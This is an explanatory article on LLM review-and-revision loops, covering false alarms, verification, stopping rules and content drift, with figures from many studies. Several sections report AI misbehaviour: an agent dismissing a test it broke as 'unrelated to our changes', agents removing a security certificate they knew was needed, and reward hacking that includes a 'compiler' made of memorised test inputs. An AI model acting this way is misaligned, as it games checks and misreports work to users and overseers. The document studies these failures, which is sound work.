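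One remedy is to act only on findings that at least two lenses raise. With ten independent lenses, this would cut the share of sound work flagged from 40% to 9%, even if any two false alarms on the same draft counted as agreement. But it would also lose much of the benefit of using different lenses. If only the sources reviewer opens the sources, no other reviewer can confirm its findings. Checking each finding separately avoids this problem.

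### How many alarms are real

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) measured false alarms and misses for six current models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. The models judged whether short Python and Java programs met their written requirements. They rejected 3.7% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. They accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs either way.

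The extra false alarms came with useful fixes and explanations. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two most demanding sets of tests. Two other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the actual defect.

An alarm is less trustworthy when fewer of the programs are buggy. A review that asks for explanations and fixes flags 99.2% of buggy programs and 5.9% of correct ones. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, it raises 9.9 real alarms and 5.3 false ones, so about 65% are real. If only one in 100 is buggy, it raises one real alarm and 5.8 false ones, so about 15% are real.

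| Buggy programs in 100 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Share real with verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.8 | 4.1 | 88% | 92% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 65% | 75% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15% | 21% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. A smaller share of its findings are correct in later rounds because earlier rounds have removed most of the real defects, while there is still as much sound work to flag by mistake. The same applies when the reviewer checks the statements in a report.

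Acting on every alarm makes this worse. Farrag's models proposed fixes for programs that were still considered correct after all the checks, and 28.9% of those fixes failed the tests or didn't run. Suppose a loop starts with 10 buggy programs in 100 and applies every proposed fix. It repairs about 9.2 and leaves 0.8, but it also breaks about 1.5 of the correct ones. That leaves 2.3 buggy programs, two thirds of which the loop created. In the next round, only about 28% of the alarms would be real. The 28.9% comes from 121 fixes, and the plausible range is 14% to 44%. Rerunning the tests would catch these breakages, since Farrag used tests to find them.

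### When the reviewer is right and the label is wrong

Farrag was repeating a study by Jin and Chen, whose results looked much worse. On average, their five models rejected 41.9% of the supposedly correct programs when giving only a verdict and 60.7% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Scored the same way, Farrag's six models rejected 14.9% and 20.3%.

Bad labels inflated these figures. In one of the three benchmarks, the test file defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded counted as correct. That benchmark's 533 program pairs also came from only 91 tasks, so one faulty program labeled correct could count against a reviewer several times. Eight such programs counted 46 times.

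Farrag first checked the labels against stronger tests, and the false-alarm rate for reviews with explanations and fixes was still 16.0%. He then found defects in 79 programs that had passed those tests. Correcting for these lowered the rate to 5.9%. In one group of 39 newly discovered faulty programs, a reviewer had already named the defect in 29. The final rates may be slightly too low, because the search concentrated on programs that reviewers had rejected.

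Labels don't explain the whole difference from the original study. Even with the original scoring, the newer models rejected only a third as many programs as in that study. The models, settings and instructions had all changed too. Stronger models also seem to raise fewer false alarms. Using the labels from before the final corrections, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

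Whoever discards findings in a review loop can repeat the mistake in the benchmark's labels. The fact that the code passes the existing tests doesn't refute a finding if those tests don't cover the case it describes.

### Confirming a finding

A check should test the draft itself for the reported defect. Farrag also had OpenAI's coding agent Codex review 300 programs, with permission to run code. It ran commands in 171 of the reviews, and in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. A working fix doesn't prove the original was broken. The agent caught every buggy program but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones, about twice the average rate of the six models on the same programs.

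Asking the same reviewer again doesn't help much. When models reviewed a program a second time after wrongly rejecting it, they reversed the rejection in only 28 of 167 cases.

A mechanical comparison does better. Farrag tested a filter that runs the original program and the proposed fix on the same inputs. The filter dismisses the finding if both always give the same output, or if the fix fails where the original works. Among Python programs with no known defect, it dismissed 30 of 58 false alarms. The share of buggy programs accepted rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. If the filter worked as well on other programs and one in 100 were buggy, it would raise the share of alarms that are real from 15% to about 26%. Most alarms would still be false, so the serious ones would need another check.

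A similar check for a document is to look at what the proposed edit would change. If a reviewer objects to a figure but the corrected sentence contains the same figure, the objection was about wording.

### What a wrong finding does to the reviser

A reviser won't reliably ignore a bad finding. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 buggy Python programs to repair. Each model tried every program once with a correct diagnosis of the bug and once with a confident diagnosis that placed the bug in the wrong part of the code.

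| Model | Repaired with correct diagnosis | Repaired with wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

The three open-weight models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen) did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. In one program, which traced a path on a grid, the code for going backwards contained a mistyped function name. The wrong diagnosis placed the bug in the code for turning right and described how to change it. Qwen3-Coder made that change and left the typo alone, and the program passed 5 of 99 tests.

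When Jaiswal and colleagues asked the models separately whether the wrong diagnosis identified the real cause, the models mostly answered that it didn't. But when told to produce a repair, they followed the diagnosis anyway. This is a good reason to ask whether a finding is true, in a separate conversation, before asking anyone to fix it.

Further wrong diagnoses did lasting damage. Jaiswal and colleagues took programs that the first wrong diagnosis had made worse and gave the models up to five more wrong diagnoses, along with the failing tests. Most of the programs that were still broken after this stayed broken after five more attempts without any outside diagnosis. The study selected the worst cases, but the results suggest that going back to the last good version is safer than trying to repair a damaged one.

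The models ran with little or no reasoning, and newer ones may resist better. All the programs also had bugs to begin with, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when correct work is wrongly flagged.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested that case with 365 tasks in which an agent's work was correct but somebody blamed it for a later problem. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. An agent found no replacement and recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. The agents had no access to the facts that would have shown whether the blame was justified, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

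The 14 models varied widely. The worst, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged correct work after finding the evidence that supported it. Agents were more likely to damage work they had just finished than earlier work that came with saved evidence. It may therefore help to store the reason for each settled point beside the draft, where the next reviser will see it. Mao and colleagues cut the damage by 74% with a gate in the software around the agent, but it relied on signals from their benchmark that an ordinary loop wouldn't have.

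### Keeping the revision small

Even a correct finding can lead to damage if the reviser does more than the finding requires. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus had correctly fixed a bug in how a web browser read colours. A reviewer reasonably asked for more tests. Claude Sonnet added them, but it also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. Sonnet labelled the failure "unrelated to our changes" and finished.

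Rerunning the checks therefore isn't enough if the reviser can explain away a failure. A safer rule is to reject any revision that makes a previously passing check fail, and let a person or a separate process decide on exceptions.

Imbue also found that longer review comments led Sonnet to make larger edits. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when given the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 when given a short summary. Opus changed 11 lines with the full reasoning and 9 with the summary. On one task, Sonnet changed four lines when given the summary, and its score stayed at 16 of 17 tests. When given the full comments, it changed 113 lines, and the score fell to 8.

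Reviewers should still explain their findings, because whoever confirms a finding needs the explanation. But a weaker reviser may do better with one sentence describing the confirmed defect and its location.

It also helps to let the reviser skip fixes it doubts. Imbue originally told Sonnet to fix the issues identified. When Sonnet was allowed to skip fixes it wasn't confident about, the worst failures disappeared, and the exact wording of the instruction hardly mattered. Such failures were already rare. In a test on 15 programs that already passed everything, the reviewer raised issues with eight, and one got worse after revision. Across the whole experiment, review and revision didn't significantly change the average score.

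### Letting the unchanged draft compete

A separate check can't confirm that a paragraph would read better in another order. For questions of taste, *Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026) makes the unchanged draft compete with its revisions. In each round, a critic lists problems, a second agent revises the draft, and a third agent combines the best parts of the old and new versions. Three judges then rank the unchanged draft, the revision and the combination without knowing which is which, giving three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. The unchanged draft wins ties, and the loop stops when it has won two rounds in a row.

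On five writing tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, a separate panel of seven judges compared Autoreason's results with those of four simpler loops. Autoreason won three tasks and averaged 27.8 points out of 35. The next best method, which criticised and revised the draft 15 times, won the other two and averaged 22.4. Autoreason used about six model calls per round while the others used about one, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

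Autoreason did poorly when a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on an open-ended task. It came last, with 7 points, on designing a notification system. The unchanged draft won only six of 50 rounds because the judges kept choosing the latest combination. With the same model, Autoreason did better on tasks with fixed facts and a word limit, winning two of three. On one of these, a 500-word pitch, ordinary criticism and revision produced 932 words and Autoreason produced 632, so both exceeded the limit.

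SHL0MS and Hermes Agent also report results on 150 programming problems. Autoreason solved 77%, compared with 74% for criticism and revision and 73% for the best of six separate attempts. These differences could easily be due to chance. The programming version also had no competition between drafts, so the 77% is not evidence for keeping the unchanged draft as an option. The model analysed the problem and why its first program had failed, then revised the program using test results.

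The judges in the writing tasks measured preference, not accuracy. Over 14 rounds, a generic business plan gained details about customer research and competitors that nobody had checked. Judges comparing two drafts may well prefer the one with more specific evidence, even if a model made it up. This kind of competition is best used for style and structure, after the facts are settled.

### The Claude Code team's pipeline

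Anthropic's Claude Code team uses most of these steps on a large scale. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) says that Claude runs the tests before proposing a change, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. The pipeline ranks the surviving findings by severity. The change also goes through a separate security review, and open findings from either review block it. O'Reilly, the technical publisher, describes a similar process with five to ten agents, each with a slightly different task.

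An agent often does the revising too. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes agents that act on a reviewer's finding and update the change before its author returns. This saves time, but a false finding that survives the vote can become an edit before a person has seen it. The votes are also less independent than they look because the bug hunters and voters are all Claude, as paddo points out.

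Wang reports that the number of merged changes more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These figures are encouraging, but they don't show how much the reviews contributed. The changes also went through automated tests, human approval for riskier code, a trial inside Anthropic and a gradual release, and the report doesn't compare them with similar changes that skipped the review. The team also limits the number of rounds.

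The revert rate is also an incomplete measure of quality. It leaves out bugs nobody noticed and faults the team dealt with by switching off a feature or adding another fix. It could also fall because the changes became smaller. And a lower rate doesn't always mean fewer reverts. If the number of changes doubled and the rate fell by 40%, the team would revert 20% more changes than before.

A team could measure what the voting adds by having the verifiers vote on every finding but ignoring their votes on a random half of the changes. It could then compare the two halves on how many wrong findings reached the reviser, how many working checks the revisions broke, and how many faults turned up after release.

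## When to stop

A refinement loop rarely ends by itself, because a model looking for defects can nearly always report one more. Whoever runs the loop therefore has to choose a stopping rule in advance. The table compares five common ones.

| Stop when | Cost | How the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| The loop reaches a set number of rounds | None beyond the rounds | It may stop just before a repair, or long after the damage began |
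| A round brings no new confirmed findings | A full review and a check of every finding | False alarms can keep the loop going, and a shared blind spot can end it too early |
| An outside check passes | Building the check and running it on every version | The check may not cover what is wrong |
| A score stops rising | Scoring every version | Small differences may be chance, and the score may reflect the reviewer's taste |
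| A draft matches an earlier one | Storing old versions | It misses near-repeats, and a repeated draft can be right or wrong |

Only a round limit is certain to end the loop, so every loop should have one. But reaching the limit is not evidence that the work is good. Contrast Security, a software-security company, ran a loop on code for changing the email address in a user's record. The reviewers all saw the main security problem but disagreed about how to fix it. After three rounds and about half an hour, the loop hit its limit with the problem unfixed and more findings than at the start. More rounds would probably not have helped, because somebody had to choose between the fixes, though this was a single experiment at one company.

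The right limit on revisions depends on the feedback. In Jiang and colleagues' exact-feedback experiment, a program listed every remaining violation. Llama 3.1 8B and several other models were still improving clearly on the exact-length tasks near the end of their eight revisions, so a limit of three would have stopped them too soon. On the other two kinds of task, most of the improvement came in the early rounds. Later rounds help much less when the feedback is only a model's opinion.

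A stopping rule based on scores needs to allow for chance. Suppose a draft and its three revisions are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the four scores will be about 2 points too high on average. A loop that keeps whichever version scored best will therefore seem to have improved the work even when it hasn't.

### Fixing programs that have no bugs

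Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, tested what happens when a model keeps fixing a program for as long as it judges the program to be buggy. They used two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, and a mix of correct and incorrect C++ programs, 40 for each of 20 programming-contest problems. In each round, the model was given only the current program, without earlier edits, test results or a description of the problem. The researchers then used hidden tests to find out which versions worked.

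The reported repair rate and damage rate are the recovery rate and harm rate of a single round. The model either rewrote the whole file or made one small edit, replacing a few lines to fix the most important bug. The table shows the results when the models always gave their most probable output.

| Model and type of edit | Recovery, from right programs | Harm, from right programs | Recovery, from wrong programs | Harm, from wrong programs |
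|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, small edits | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen, whole file | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini, small edits | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini, whole file | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |

When Qwen made small edits to programs that were right at first, a round broke 42.4% of the programs that were right at that point and repaired 4.1% of those that earlier rounds had broken. If these rates held in every round, of 100 programs that started right, 58 would be right after one round, 35 after two and 23 after three. The rates were slightly worse when Qwen started from wrong programs, but so few of those ever became right that the 44.0% break rate is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The repair rate exceeded the break rate only when Gemini rewrote whole files that were wrong to begin with.

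Many runs never settled on a final version. In one, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation, put it back in the next round, and would have continued forever. Each time, it explained why the current line was wrong. Some cycles alternated between a right version and a wrong one, so if the number of rounds were fixed, the final version would be right or wrong depending on whether that number was odd or even.

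Whole-file edits did less harm and led to fewer and shorter cycles. Wang-Lin and colleagues offer two hypotheses for this. A model that rewrites the whole file may be able to keep its logic consistent, while a small edit may need another edit to compensate for it. A model may also often be able to write a given program correctly in only one way, so it can produce that version in full but has trouble patching a different version that also works. The programs were short, with a median of about 40 lines, so the result doesn't show that rewriting is safer for long documents, where a model has many more chances to change something by accident.

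Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that tracks whether the model classifies a program as buggy. When they suppressed it, the loop stopped editing, so all the correct programs stayed correct but none of the wrong ones were fixed. A reviewer that reports no bugs may therefore just be less likely to report them.

### Repeated drafts as a warning

Repetition is also common when the feedback is perfect. In the exact-feedback experiment, 79% to 90% of failed runs produced the same draft more than once, depending on the type of task. Jiang and colleagues looked at 6,274 exact-length runs that had not succeeded after four revisions. The more a run had repeated itself, the less likely it was to succeed in the next four. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about 95% lower for runs with nothing but repetition than for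 runs with none. This estimate adjusts for how far each draft was from its target, but repetition may still be a symptom of a hard task rather than a cause of failure.

Clearing the conversation didn't help much once a run had begun to repeat itself. Jiang and colleagues tested this on runs by Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B, removing the earlier drafts and feedback but keeping the current draft. The share of next revisions that were new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM, but final success rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5 for GLM, to 8.3%. A repeated draft is therefore a good reason to end the run and try a different model, a fresh draft or a person.

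A program can easily detect exact repeats by comparing each draft with all the earlier ones. In prose, a model may alternate between two claims but word them differently each time. A list of each round's edits makes this easier to spot. If a reviewer asks for a change that would undo an earlier confirmed fix, somebody should settle the point before the reviser changes it again.

### How far this carries over to stronger models

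The high harm rates probably don't carry over. Farrag's six newer models were told what each program had to do, and their results imply that a round would repair about 92% of buggy programs and break about 1.7% of correct ones. If those rates held from round to round, accuracy would approach 98%. Some of this advantage probably comes from the stated requirements, because a reviewer without them has to guess whether an unusual line is a mistake. Strong models also seem less likely to get stuck, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 hardly ever failed the tasks with exact feedback.

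Better models don't guarantee that a review loop will end. paddo and InfoQ, both drawing on Anthropic's account of its own process, report that one change to Claude Code went through more than fifty review rounds overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. If reviews keep finding problems in a change, it may have a design problem that no single fix will solve. The limit of three is one team's choice, and nobody seems to have shown that it is better than two or five.

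paddo's own loop has no limit. One large change went round after round, and every round found more bugs in how the program handled refunds. Many were real, but paddo suspects that some came from the previous round's fixes.

### Why the findings don't run out

Even a low false-alarm rate can keep a review loop going if the work is long. Suppose a report contains 400 statements, all correct, and a review wrongly objects to each one 1% of the time. The chance of a clean review is 0.99^400, or 1.8%. If the false alarms are independent and the revisions do no damage, getting a clean review will take 56 rounds on average. If a separate check dismisses nine out of ten false alarms, the average falls to 1.5 rounds. The stopping rule should therefore count only confirmed findings.

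In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) found that a single review by a fresh session did better than procedures in which the reviewer could ask questions, read the answers and review again. The extra rounds found slightly more of the real errors but raised 62% more false alarms. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, the single review scored 0.376, the best-known variant with questions and answers 0.303, and a repeat review that couldn't see the earlier exchange 0.263. Song reports that reviewers began to invent findings once they had run out of real errors, and that some began to criticise the conversation instead of the work. Some false alarms are acceptable in return for catching more real errors if the loop confirms its findings, so these results are mainly a reason not to act on every finding.

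Revisions can also introduce new defects. Suppose each fix introduces half a new defect on average. Ten defects will then take 20 fixes, because the first ten fixes create five defects, fixing those creates 2.5, and so on. With 0.9 new defects per fix, the total rises to 100, and with one or more, the loop never finishes. Recording how many confirmed findings concern text written in the previous round helps detect this problem. If most of them do, the loop is mainly fixing defects it introduced.

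### Satisfying the reviewer instead of the task

Each revision is meant to meet the reviewer's objections, so if the reviewer's standard differs from what the task needs, repeated rounds can make the work less suited to the task. The risk is greater when the same model writes and reviews, because it may misread the task in the same way in both roles.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 revise each of 23 college application essays five times, with the same model acting as author and judge. The judge scored the essays for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality. Human raters used the same criteria but saw only one version of any essay.

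GPT-3.5's scores for its revisions rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last revision. Another GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the history, gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation came from taking part in the loop. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also stopped being statistically significant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the history. The human scores kept rising along with the judge's only for grammar and punctuation.

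GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its later revisions rose. Pan and colleagues also describe Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that scores became more inflated as self-refinement continued. Xu and colleagues mostly judged quality by comparing the output with reference answers, and used a human rater in only one experiment.

These are old models, but newer ones have a similar problem when tests replace the judge. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, without adding new requirements. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test did both in one query.

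Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests. But Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests under each of three methods for choosing which version to refine next. The gap was largest on the largest programs. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of memorised test inputs.

More rounds didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings it grew. Keeping the version with the best visible score didn't solve the problem either. This method produced the largest gap of the three with the agent Codex, though it did better than a more elaborate search with the agent OpenCode. Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent improved its score without doing what the user wanted. That label is a little too strong for some of the failures, because an honest programmer can also write parts that work separately and fail together.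 For deciding when to stop, the cause matters less than the fact that a program can get a perfect visible score and still not work.

### Growth and decay over long tasks

Long loops can lose good material without any reviewer noticing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of edits that should cancel out and restore the original document. In one pair, the model split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, with ten such pairs (20 edits) in a row.

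The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content, measured by a score that falls when material is missing or altered. About 80% of the loss came from occasional large failures, in which a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points. Such a failure happened at least once in 38% of Gemini's runs and half of Claude's. Weaker models mostly deleted material, but the best ones mostly altered it, so counting the entries before and after an edit would miss much of the damage.

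A short trial doesn't always predict how a model will do over many edits. After two edits, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 out of 100, but after 20 they scored 48 and 64. In a longer test of four GPT models, scores were still falling after 100 edits. Giving models basic tools for editing files and running code didn't help. However, 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly.

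These edits reorganised whole documents, and nobody checked them along the way, so a loop that corrects one sentence at a time should lose less content. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. It is worth comparing each version with the previous one and investigating any change that doesn't address a confirmed finding. Most of the loss comes in a few large steps, so going back one version can save most of the content.

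Work can also get worse as it is extended. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs and then extended them several times to meet new requirements, across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages, and no agent got through all the stages of any problem. This standard is strict, because the tests from earlier stages still counted and one early mistake could cause every later stage to fail. When only the tests for the current stage counted, the best result was 28.1%.

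The code also became harder to maintain. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated, compared with 53% of the human-written projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, as the agent added nearly identical code for one option after another. Telling agents to avoid such habits produced cleaner code at the start but generally didn't slow the decline. It also lowered GPT-5.5's success rate from 14.8% to 9.2%.

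A refinement loop isn't supposed to add requirements, but reviewers add them whenever they ask for another feature, example or section. Each addition gives the next round more to review. The sorting step can prevent this by comparing every finding with the original instructions and putting requests that go beyond them on a separate list for the person who commissioned the work.

### A worked rule

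Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) write in *Looping Is Not Reliability* that "iteration supplies proposals, not reliability." Their system for repairing code saves checkpoints and certifies the program again after each revision, so one version's result doesn't carry over to the next. The same simple rule works for most loops.

1. Before the first round, set aside some outside checks that neither the reviewers nor the reviser will see.
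2. Save the original draft and every revision, and record which checks each version passed.
3. Stop after three rounds. Stop earlier if a round brings no confirmed findings or a draft repeats an earlier one. Allow more rounds only if an outside check supplies exact feedback and the results are still improving.
4. Run the hidden checks on every saved version, including the original, and choose the one that does best. If two versions tie, use the visible checks, and if they still tie, take the earlier version.
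5. If a hidden check still fails or a serious finding remains open, give the work to a person.

Suppose a library wants a program that turns its door counts into monthly reports. Someone writes 40 tests from the requirements, uses 28 in the review loop and holds back the other 12, which each combine several features, such as a month with both a public holiday and a broken sensor. The loop runs for three rounds, with these results.

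| Version | Visible tests passed, out of 28 | Hidden tests passed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 21 | 7 |
| Round 1 | 26 | 10 |
| Round 2 | 28 | 10 |
| Round 3 | 28 | 8 |

The visible tests don't distinguish between the last two versions, and a loop that keeps its latest draft would deliver the worse one. The rule selects the version from round 2, which still fails two hidden tests, so it goes to a person with the failed tests, the open findings and the edits from round 3. Any disagreement between reviewers should go to that person too, since another round is unlikely to settle it.

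The hidden tests are useful only while the reviser hasn't seen them. If the person gives the reviser the two failures and restarts the loop, the next choice between versions needs new hidden tests. For a written report, a person could do the hidden check by recalculating a few figures and opening a few sources, chosen at random after the loop has ended.

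## Loops on unfamiliar problems

The library's staff could write 40 tests for its reporting program because they knew what the program had to do. They couldn't write a test for the memo's main question, how many people would have come this June under the old hours, because nobody knows the answer. In a refinement loop on a question like this, the reviewers will still report findings, the reviser will act on them, and the last draft will probably read better than the first. But the findings are less likely to be right, and wrong ones are harder to notice.

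### Unfamiliar to the model or to the user

A problem can be unfamiliar to the model, to the user running the loop, or to both. It is unfamiliar to the user when they couldn't recognise a right answer, even if many textbooks contain it. The table gives an example of each combination from the library memo.

| | Familiar to the user | Unfamiliar to the user |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the model** | The percentage rise in visits | Whether four Saturdays are enough to rule out chance |
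| **Unfamiliar to the model** | How the library counts its visitors | How many people would have come under the old hours |

The percentage is the easy case because the reviewers are good at arithmetic and the librarian can check them with a calculator. The statistical question is also routine for a model, so the loop may well answer it correctly, but the librarian can't tell whether it has. The answer is already known, so the librarian can look it up in a textbook or ask a statistician.

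The counting method is the reverse case, where the user knows something the model doesn't. No model could have learned that this library replaced its door sensor over the winter, but a member of staff could explain it in a sentence. The best remedy is to put such knowledge in the instructions before the first round. The last combination is the dangerous one, because neither the reviewers nor the person reading their reports would recognise a right answer.

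When the charity evaluator GiveWell tried AI critique on its research in six areas of grantmaking, the critiques helped most where there was plenty of research that it hadn't yet used. One model summarised the academic literature on a health programme, and a second compared the summary with GiveWell's analysis and looked for gaps. GiveWell asked for 20 to 30 possible critiques and then the best 15. On syphilis treatment, the models found several studies that the staff didn't know about. They added little on insecticide-treated bed nets, which GiveWell had already reviewed thoroughly.

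About 85% of the model's critiques of GiveWell's work either misunderstood it or were unlikely to affect its conclusions. The model couldn't pick out the useful ones, so researchers did, which took about 75 minutes per programme. If each run produced its full 15 critiques, about two were useful, and each of those took over half an hour of staff time to find. GiveWell later guessed that newer models had raised the useful share to about 30%. It hasn't rigorously compared this with letting the researchers spend the same time reading the literature. These were single reviews rather than loops. A loop that passed all 15 critiques to a reviser without this sorting would have made about two good edits and a dozen pointless or harmful ones.

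### What changes when the model is on new ground

First drafts are wrong more often on unfamiliar problems. Experiments support this, although they usually can't separate unfamiliar problems from difficult ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, did far worse at first on expert questions than on logic puzzles, and when it revised its answers to the expert questions, it replaced most of the few right ones with wrong ones. So having more errors to correct helps a loop only if the model can still recognise them.

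On an unfamiliar problem, a reviewer also lacks a pattern of the right answer to compare the draft with. A reviewer checking arithmetic knows how a percentage rise works, so it can spot a wrong one. Without such a pattern, it has to rely on features that usually accompany good work, such as a clear structure or a direct answer to the question. The experiments by Stav and colleagues support part of this, since revision helped more where answers were easier to check. But they didn't vary familiarity while keeping difficulty the same, so the size of the effect of unfamiliarity is unknown.

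On an unfamiliar problem, the writer and the reviewer may share a mistaken premise. If the problem were familiar, the wrong premise would tend to produce an answer that conflicts with solved examples. Without that conflict, the reviewer may confirm that the draft follows from an assumption neither model has questioned. Experiments on panels have shown that models share blind spots, and in Google DeepMind's work on open mathematics problems, described below, many answers that misread the question passed a model's review. The writer and the reviewer probably misread those questions for the same reason, but this is an inference.

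Finally, revision may move the work towards what is usual in better-known fields. Suppose a company's payroll program stores money in tenths of a cent, so it divides by 1,000 to get dollars. Most programs store cents and divide by 100. A reviser without information about the company's system could change the 1,000 to 100 and make the amounts on every payslip ten times too large. In the translation study, revisers moved texts towards their own usual style. This is experimental evidence that revision can have this effect on style, but it is an inference that the same happens with facts and methods.

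Ideas from another field can also help solve a problem. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an internal OpenAI model used number theory to disprove Paul Erdős's geometry conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. So a rule against importing common methods would be too strict. It is better to ask the reviser to justify any edit that replaces an unusual choice with a common one, and to show those edits to someone who knows why the original choice was made.

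A strong model can succeed on unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how the model did on games whose rules it had to work out as it played. It scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that let it reuse its earlier reasoning, and it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The games respond to every move, so the model soon sees evidence against a wrong guess about the rules. A model reviewing a causal claim in a memo gets no such response.

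### When judgment is all there is

Plans for future research are a good test of judgment, because nobody can look up whether a plan will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research plans an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the plans and ten researchers scored them. The test consists of 92 pairs drawn from 50 plans.

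The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred plan 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none did reliably better than the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers would score 77%.

Even the researchers found the task hard, agreeing on only 53% of pairs when they first scored plans written for the same question. Agreement rose to 68% among researchers who had discussed the plans with a colleague and felt strongly confident, and it rose further when the two plans' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The 92 pairs come from these clearer cases, so the 77% describes expert agreement on a favourable selection. It doesn't show that the preferred plans would have led to better research.

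A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score about 15 plans on their own before discussing them, or about six minutes per plan. This is a fair objection to treating their preferences as the truth, but it does less to excuse the models, which failed to predict judgments that experts could make after a short reading.

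Anyone writing a review prompt can learn from the models' mistakes. Each plan had been written to answer a particular question, and the instructions asked judges not to concentrate on how well it did so, but the models often did. When both plans answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations were based mainly on how well the plans answered it, compared with 5% when the plans answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though this was tested on only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two plans also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Baig and colleagues found that more reasoning reliably helped only Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort.

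A reviewer of unfamiliar work may check whether it meets the requirements instead of judging its merit. Withholding the original instructions from a reviewer that compares two ideas might help. It might also help to ask for each comparison twice, with the order of the ideas reversed the second time. A preference that changes with the order isn't worth acting on.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar gap between how good a research idea looks and how good it is. The study compared papers published in 2026 with more than 90,000 research proposals that six models wrote using literature up to 2025. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the models' proposals closest to the real papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human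 paper shared did worst. The real papers had an advantage, since researchers tend to drop weak ideas before publication. Still, presentation is the part of these proposals that least needs improvement from a loop.

A model can also rank work fairly sensibly and still score nearly all of it too high. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, compared five ways of having models assess papers on 232 submissions to the ICLR conference. In the main test, GPT-4o-mini read only titles and abstracts. When it scored each paper from 1 to 10, 97% of the scores fell between 6 and 8. It gave a score below 6 to only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6.

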